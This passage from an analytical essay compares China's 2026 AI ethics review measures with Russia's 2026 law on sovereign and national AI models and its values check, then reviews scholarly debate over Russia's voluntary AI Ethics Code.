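- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The entry on public opinion concerns political control at least as much as ethics in the usual sense. In its introduction to the 2025 draft, CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* interpreted the aim as ensuring that technology does not endanger lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". The final text refers more blandly to public order, but the inclusion of opinion-shaping systems supports CSET's interpretation.

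Fewer projects may reach the outside experts than the list suggests. Under Article 26, a developer can skip the outside review if the project already falls under registration, filing or approval rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those rules include ethical requirements. The ministry says this is meant to reduce the burden on companies. Many public chatbots would probably qualify, though the state still examines them under those other rules.

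The system's main weakness is that most reviews take place inside the organisation that wants the project to succeed. Article 9 requires the organisation to protect the committee's independence, but the organisation also provides the committee's staff, offices and money. Government oversight partly offsets this. Organisations must register their committees and high-risk projects on a national platform and submit annual reports, and a service centre may not both review and re-examine the same project.

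The Chinese measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress, so the punishment depends on which law a company has broken. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected provincial-level regions to work out how to run the ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). It is too early to tell how often committees reject a project.

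### Russia's law of July 2026

President Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on supporting the development of AI technologies, on 26 July 2026. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported its publication on the official legal portal the same day. The law has 13 articles, and *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) describes it as a framework that the government will fill in with further rules. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and most of the practical duties follow on 1 March 2027.

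The law covers large foundation models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, serve as a basis for other software, and have at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). This threshold is low by current standards, since some models that run on a phone exceed it. Thotahewage and Tarasenko give YandexGPT, Sber's GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples of large foundation models.

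According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have regulated the whole AI market, created a category of "trusted" models and divided liability in detail among developers, operators and others. Parliament dropped all of this before adopting the law.

The remaining provisions centre on two statuses for AI models, sovereign and national. To qualify for either, the developer must be a Russian company majority-controlled by the state or by a Russian citizen without a second nationality. It must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and its model must pass a check for compliance with Russian law and traditional values. A sovereign model must be Russian at every stage, and its developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may use foreign components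 under an open-source licence, as long as the Russian developer determines its essential characteristics.

Developers with either status must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. In return, they can receive state support, such as money, property or guarantees. They may also train their models on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if the works are lawfully obtained or freely accessible.

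The government may reserve certain uses for sovereign or national models, though the law does not ban foreign models. The explanatory note mentions state information systems. Models already in use in such areas on 1 March 2027 can stay until 1 September 2032 if the data remain in Russia. The statuses are therefore voluntary for a company selling chatbots to the public, but a company that wants government customers may soon, in effect, need one.

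#### The values check

A Russian presidential decree of November 2022 defines traditional values by listing them. The list includes human rights and freedoms along with patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material, but it includes no method for scoring a chatbot's answers against these values.

In August 2026 the business news site BFM.ru, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reported plans for laboratories to test AI models. Testing would be voluntary, and models that passed could qualify for state support and public procurement. In October Tatyana Matveeva of the Presidential Administration told a forum that officials were still drafting the rules, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In late November the Ministry of Digital Development released a package of these rules, which it had prepared with the industry, for public comment, the technology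 site CNews reported.

The draft makes the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences the only body that tests models, with funding from the federal budget. According to the independent broadcaster TV Rain, which found the document on 30 November, a developer would disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that its servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API. The institute would then put test questions to the model and compare the answers with reference data, partly by using other neural networks as judges. It would update and publish the questions no more than once a year. The rules are due to take effect on 1 March 2027, but the ministry could still change them.

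Much will depend on who writes the reference answers. Courts can interpret Russian law, but people who accept the same list of values could reasonably disagree about whether an answer on divorce or military service respects them. Publishing the questions would let outsiders see what the state expects, but would also let developers train a model to pass that year's test.

#### Labels and penalties

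Labelling AI-generated content is optional for the person who creates it. Pepeliaev Group describes it as a right, as do Thotahewage and Tarasenko. The duties fall on companies that provide the tools. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (Kurbanov and Mikheeva, 2026) explains that owners of large models must make it possible to embed a warning in generated audio, video or images, and that online platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people add one when they post. Publishing a fake video without a label does not in itself violate this law.

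Kurbanov and Mikheeva note that violators will be liable, but the authorities have not yet introduced specific sanctions. A draft government resolution would make the Ministry of Digital Development the main regulator.

#### What is left for the Code

None of the three law firms' summaries mentions the Code or any provision on ethics codes. A summary could omit a passing reference, but a rule that made the Code binding or gave its signatories privileges would be important enough to report.

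The law nevertheless narrows the scope of the Code, which applies only to matters that legislation and technical regulation do not cover. From March 2027, legislation will cover the security and documentation of sovereign and national models, the tools for labelling content, and notices to users about who owns what a large model generates. The Code will still be the main AI-specific text on discrimination, human supervision and telling people that an AI system is involved in a decision about them. It will also remain relevant to smaller models, which the law does not cover. The Code's scope would have narrowed considerably more if parliament had kept the original bill's rules on liability.

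### A project in China, a model in Russia

Both states now review AI against official standards, but they review different things.

| | China's ethics review | Russia's check under the draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A research or development project | A large model's answers, architecture and hosting |
| Who needs it | Organisations whose AI work may create ethical risks | Developers seeking sovereign or national status |
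| Reviewer | An ethics committee or service centre, plus outside experts for listed work | The Ivannikov Institute |
| Standard | Six ethical criteria | Russian law and traditional values |
| Result of failure | The project lacks approval | The model lacks the status but remains legal |

The Chinese reviewers can ask about training data and intended users before anyone is harmed, and they can stop the work, but they are often colleagues of the people they review. The Russian institute would be independent of the developer, though its conclusion would determine only whether a model qualifies for a status.

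This difference matters to someone refused a loan. A Chinese bank developing a credit-scoring system would probably have to show its committee how it had chosen the data and tried to prevent discrimination. A Russian bank's scoring model is unlikely to be a general-purpose model with a billion parameters, so the new law probably would not apply to it. Even if the bank used a large language model with sovereign status, the values check would examine the model's answers to test questions, not the bank's record of refusals. A Russian applicant would still depend on the bank's willingness to follow the Code and on whatever protection Russia's other laws provide.

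## What have scholars concluded from comparing them?

Scholars disagree about why Russia leaves so much to the companies that signed the Code. Critics see this as a favour to industry or as part of a system of state control, while defenders describe it as real co-operation between government, business and science.

Many of the authors have ties to the Code. Several work at HSE University, which helped to draft it. The director of the MGIMO AI Centre sits on the Commission, whose chairman also publishes on Russian AI regulation. These ties matter when an author praises the Code on little evidence, though they do not make anyone's findings false.

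### A gift to industry

In the best-known critical account, *The Limitation of Ethics-Based Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Papyshev and Yarime (2022) draw on 50 interviews with Russian policymakers, company representatives and academics. They conclude that large technology companies strongly influenced the country's approach to AI. The companies saw a chance to escape oversight by having concrete measures removed from the policy. The government had reason to agree because it wanted to protect the local IT sector against sanctions, partly by lifting regulatory barriers for Russian companies, and believed that the public would gain more from domestic innovation than from consumer protection.

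They call the result a "regulatory gift", meaning that a government deliberately relaxes the rules for an industry because it expects the public to benefit. In regulatory capture, by contrast, an industry gets the regulator to serve its interests at the public's expense. The Russian companies wanted the relaxed rules, but on this account the government also meant well in granting them. The danger is that unenforceable principles leave room for ethics washing.

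*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines ethics washing as talking about ethics in order to attract less public scrutiny and escape rules that would force a company to give something up. Its examples are Western. One comes from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's AI expert group, and another from Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, who concluded in 2019 that corporate lobbying had succeeded in shaping academic research.

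Interviews are better for finding out what the people involved wanted than what companies did afterwards, though some interviewees may exaggerate their influence. The article appeared online in December 2022, when the Code was less than 14 months old. It explains how the system arose and why ethics washing was possible, but does not establish that any signatory engaged in it.

The Code's lack of penalties and the industry's influence on the Commission fit the argument well. Company employees also edit the guidance. A publication by AI Alliance Russia (2025) lists Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank, the Commission's chairman, as editor-in-chief and a Yandex director as scientific editor. The other two editors also work for Sberbank, although the contributors include a vice-president of the Federal Chamber of Lawyers.

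*What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) reports that Russia's revised AI strategy calls for removing excessive administrative barriers by 2030. The paper, whose three authors are all from Sberbank, also cites surveys in which the share of AI developers who considered regulation a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. This decline is what one would expect if the government had favoured the industry, but a survey of developers cannot show whether consumers were worse off as a result.

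Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), of HSE University, raise the possibility in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* that joining the Code could bring benefits if the government made it a precondition for support. That would give the government some power over companies that wanted its money, even without a binding rule.

### State control or collaboration

In *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, Ignatov and Kerimi use securitisation theory, which studies how governments present an issue as a threat to justify exceptional powers. They argue that Russia gives its security and law enforcement agencies extensive powers over AI, and that the state influences the main companies on the market. Ignatov works at a Russian presidential academy, so some of this criticism comes from within Russia.

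Their argument is compatible with the idea of a regulatory gift, because a government can spare companies from consumer protection rules and still control them through ownership, funding and security law. But their argument applies more to the system around the Code than to the Code itself, which gives the security agencies no powers.

Mikhailovsky and Seredkina (2025), in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World*, think outsiders underestimate how much Russia's government, companies and scientists work together. They begin with a typology of "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to build and run AI independently and according to its own values. A research group led by Gu Chao in Beijing drew up the typology with the help of Chinese chatbots and presented it in May 2025. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina then got a second version from ChatGPT and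 added their own corrections.

| | Gu's group | ChatGPT | Mikhailovsky and Seredkina |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: central control | High | Very high | High |
| China: collaboration | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Russia: central control | High | Moderate | Centrally managed |
| Russia: collaboration | Low | Low | Much higher than outsiders often assume |

The authors treat the differences over China as a sign of cultural bias, but a chatbot's answer depends on its training data and on the question, so it is poor evidence of how a country governs AI. On Russia, the Chinese and American versions both describe collaboration as low. The authors' correction therefore depends almost entirely on what they say about the Code.

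As evidence, they list the Code's contributors, including the Bank of Russia, HSE University, the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Sber and Yandex. They also point to the ethics officers whom signatories appoint, and quote a 2022 article in which Maslova and three co-authors praised the drafting as an "analytical-deliberative approach".

The list shows that many institutions took part, but not what any of them changed or whose objections the drafters rejected. Ethics officers are a real mechanism, but the claim that every signatory has one is wrong, because associate signatories do not take part in that system. The quotation from Maslova and her co-authors gives their opinion of the process rather than a record of it.

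Mikhailovsky and Seredkina also judge Russia and China by different standards. They lower China's rating because its companies work within a framework set by the Communist Party and are not equal partners. Yet in Russia the president called for the Code, and a sovereign wealth fund was among the Alliance's members. The public is missing from the Russian collaboration too. They themselves say that Russian society takes practically no part in decisions about science and technology.

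Other Russian scholars describe the Code in similar terms. The MGIMO AI Centre calls it the result of a year's search for compromise between the state, academia and business. The legal scholar Yu. G. Arzamasov, quoted by Buryaga and colleagues, wrote that the government had chosen soft regulation "in concert with AI companies", large corporations, universities and banks.

None of this refutes Papyshev and Yarime, because a regulatory gift also requires government and industry to work together. The disagreement is about who benefited. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina do not cite the earlier study or discuss what should happen when a signatory breaks the Code, so they do not answer the criticism about enforcement. They also concede that the Code's ethical provisions remain "largely declarative".

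Evidence about signatories' conduct could help settle the matter, but none of these studies provides it. Buryaga and colleagues count 335 businesses, 21 government agencies and 50 international participants as of April 2025. Their total of 406 is about half the Alliance's figure from seven months earlier, perhaps because the newer count leaves out associates. A count of members cannot show whether a bank checks its loan decisions more carefully after signing. A useful study would compare companies that signed the Code with similar companies that did not, both before and after the signing, since careful companies may be more likely to sign.

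### Why the texts sound alike

In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Standards and Recommendations*, Leushina and Karpov (2022) try to explain why AI ethics documents resemble one another. They compared the Recommendation and the Code with standards from the engineers' association IEEE and the international standards body ISO. They argue that many such organisations wanted a common foundation to which countries could later add their own values and traditions, so the texts had to be general and contain little more than good wishes.

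The authors call the documents "toothless" but do not regard this as a failure. In their view, a code should identify problems for later laws and technical standards to solve. They find that the organisations differ in how strongly they press for compliance and in whether they provide for certification. For example, UNESCO urges governments to put its principles into law, while the Code encourages voluntary certification. The IEEE 7000 standard gives organisations a procedure for building their own values into a product, rather than defining ethical AI.

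Some of their claims do not hold for the OECD Principles and the Chinese Norms, which they did not study. They consider it a special feature of the Code that users should learn when they are dealing with AI, but the OECD and Chinese texts go further. They also complain that ethics codes overlook the scientists who create the technology, but the Norms have separate requirements for research and development.

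Perov and Golovkov, in *Ethics Documents in the Field of AI*, compared the Code with texts from the European Union and IEEE and found them "largely repetitive". They criticise all the documents for lacking a section on practical application. This is only partly fair to the Code, because its second section sets up ethics officers and the Commission but does not tell an officer how to decide a difficult case.

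Their observation about transparency is more useful. They say Russian documents focus on openness about processes and the use of AI, while foreign ones focus mostly on whether people can understand the system itself. Someone refused a loan, for example, would learn that the bank used AI under the first approach, and why the application failed under the second.

Savvina is more concerned with what the documents leave out, and complains that they avoid war. This is somewhat overstated, since one of the four texts compared, the Asilomar principles drawn up at a 2017 conference in California, includes a principle on an AI arms race. Only the Code expressly limits itself to civilian systems. Savvina argues that ethical rules must be possible to follow in the world as it is. A military pilot's code, for example, would hardly forbid every action that might kill someone. AI is already used on the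 battlefield, as with Israel's SMASH system in Gaza, which tracks a target chosen by the operator and fires when a hit is most likely. Savvina therefore thinks a promise that AI will benefit all humanity sounds like fantasy.

This objection is strong against the documents' universal language, and it applies equally to the OECD and Chinese texts. It is weaker against their civilian rules, since a bank can avoid discrimination whether or not an army follows the same principles. Savvina also argues from Marxist premises that AI cannot benefit everyone under capitalism, which will persuade only readers who accept those premises.

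The MGIMO AI Centre describes the Chinese and Russian texts one after the other but hardly compares them. It says China's Article 14 permits no monopolies of any kind, but the article only forbids using data and platform monopolies to disrupt competition. The Centre also reports that China is tightening state control over technology and ranks last for internet freedom, but it makes no similar remarks about Russia. It expected separate codes to follow for different parts of the economy, and codes for medicine and finance have since appeared.

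### Culture, competition and incentives

Culture is one explanation for the differences between these similar-sounding texts. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina argue that Western standards of responsible innovation are not neutral, because they assume that independent individuals debate the aims of technology in public. They believe China draws instead on Confucian ideas of harmony and virtue, and that its experts speak for the people much as scholar-officials once did. Russia emphasises the common good, tradition and technological sovereignty.

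They are right that a standard can have a political origin, but it can still be useful elsewhere. A loan applicant in Moscow or Beijing may want an explanation as much as one in Paris. They also cite a review of more than 60 AI strategies and programmes, in which nearly 80% mentioned diversity and inclusion but only about 20% included concrete mechanisms. They use this gap between words and mechanisms to criticise Western universalism, but it is also the main complaint against the Code.

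In their evidence on China, they mistakenly list "harmony and friendliness" among the main imperatives of the 2021 Norms. The phrase is a heading from the 2019 governance principles, and none of the Norms' six basic requirements has that title.

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German research institute on China, gives reason to doubt that Chinese people simply leave such matters to experts. When the head of the search company Baidu said in 2018 that Chinese people cared less about privacy, he met fierce opposition online. A visitor to a wildlife park in Hangzhou sued over its facial recognition gates and won. In a 2019 survey, more than 70% of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition.

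The role of the state may explain more about national AI strategies than Confucianism does. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) summarises research by Papyshev that compared these strategies using topic modelling, a statistical method for finding themes in texts. Post-Soviet and East Asian countries both prioritised state-led development, although post-Soviet countries have no Confucian tradition. EU countries emphasised control, while Britain, the United States and Ireland relied more on the private sector. The study covers strategies, so it cannot explain particular clauses in ethics codes.

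In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, Pomozova and Litvak (2025) see AI ethics as a contest between states over whose ideas will become the standard. They argue that similar wording can hide different aims. They think Russia has lagged behind but could form an "ethical coalition" with countries that share its values. The article is partly a recommendation to Russia, and it examines Russia's national AI strategy rather than the Code.

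The Code's history supports the idea of competition, though not quite in the way these scholars imagine. Neznamov and colleagues report that the revised strategy aims to promote Russian ethical standards abroad, and the Alliance has recruited dozens of foreign signatories. But the English text the Alliance now offers them sounds more universal and no more Russian than the original.

In China, commercial incentives can directly undermine the principles. As MERICS explains, the government writes the rules for AI companies, supports them financially and is often a major customer. A company may therefore promise to respect privacy while selling surveillance tools to the police. The facial recognition company Megvii set up an ethics committee, but one of its listed members said he had never joined. A Megvii executive also sat on the state committee that wrote the 2019 principles, and reports have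 linked the company to software for tracking ethnic minorities.

The report predates the Norms, so it cannot measure their effect. But the conflict of interest remained, because the Norms created no independent inspector and did not change who buys surveillance technology.

### After the rules of 2026

These scholars wrote before China and Russia adopted their binding rules in 2026. Papyshev and Yarime's word "unenforceable" still fits the Code but no longer fits all Russian AI regulation, since developers of sovereign and national models now face legal duties. Russia's law otherwise continues the pattern they described, favouring Russian developers and omitting the original bill's rules on liability. Finding out whether companies asked for that omission would require new interviews.

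The law also adds support for the view that the state is in control. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina had suggested adding cultural identity and technological sovereignty to the Code. Similar ideas entered the law instead, as a check for traditional values and a requirement of Russian ownership. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* attributes Russia's interest in domestic language models to fear of Western models that contradict official propaganda. The source is partisan, but the values check does give the state influence over its preferred models' answers.

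MERICS found a gap between principles and practice in China. China's ethics review narrows that gap because a committee can now stop a project, but the incentives still conflict because the company usually pays for the committee and the government is still a customer.

Leushina and Karpov expected ethics codes to develop into regulation, and so far China fits that expectation better than Russia does. They report that in 2021 Russia's Federation Council proposed putting the Code into law. The law that parliament passed five years later left the Code voluntary.
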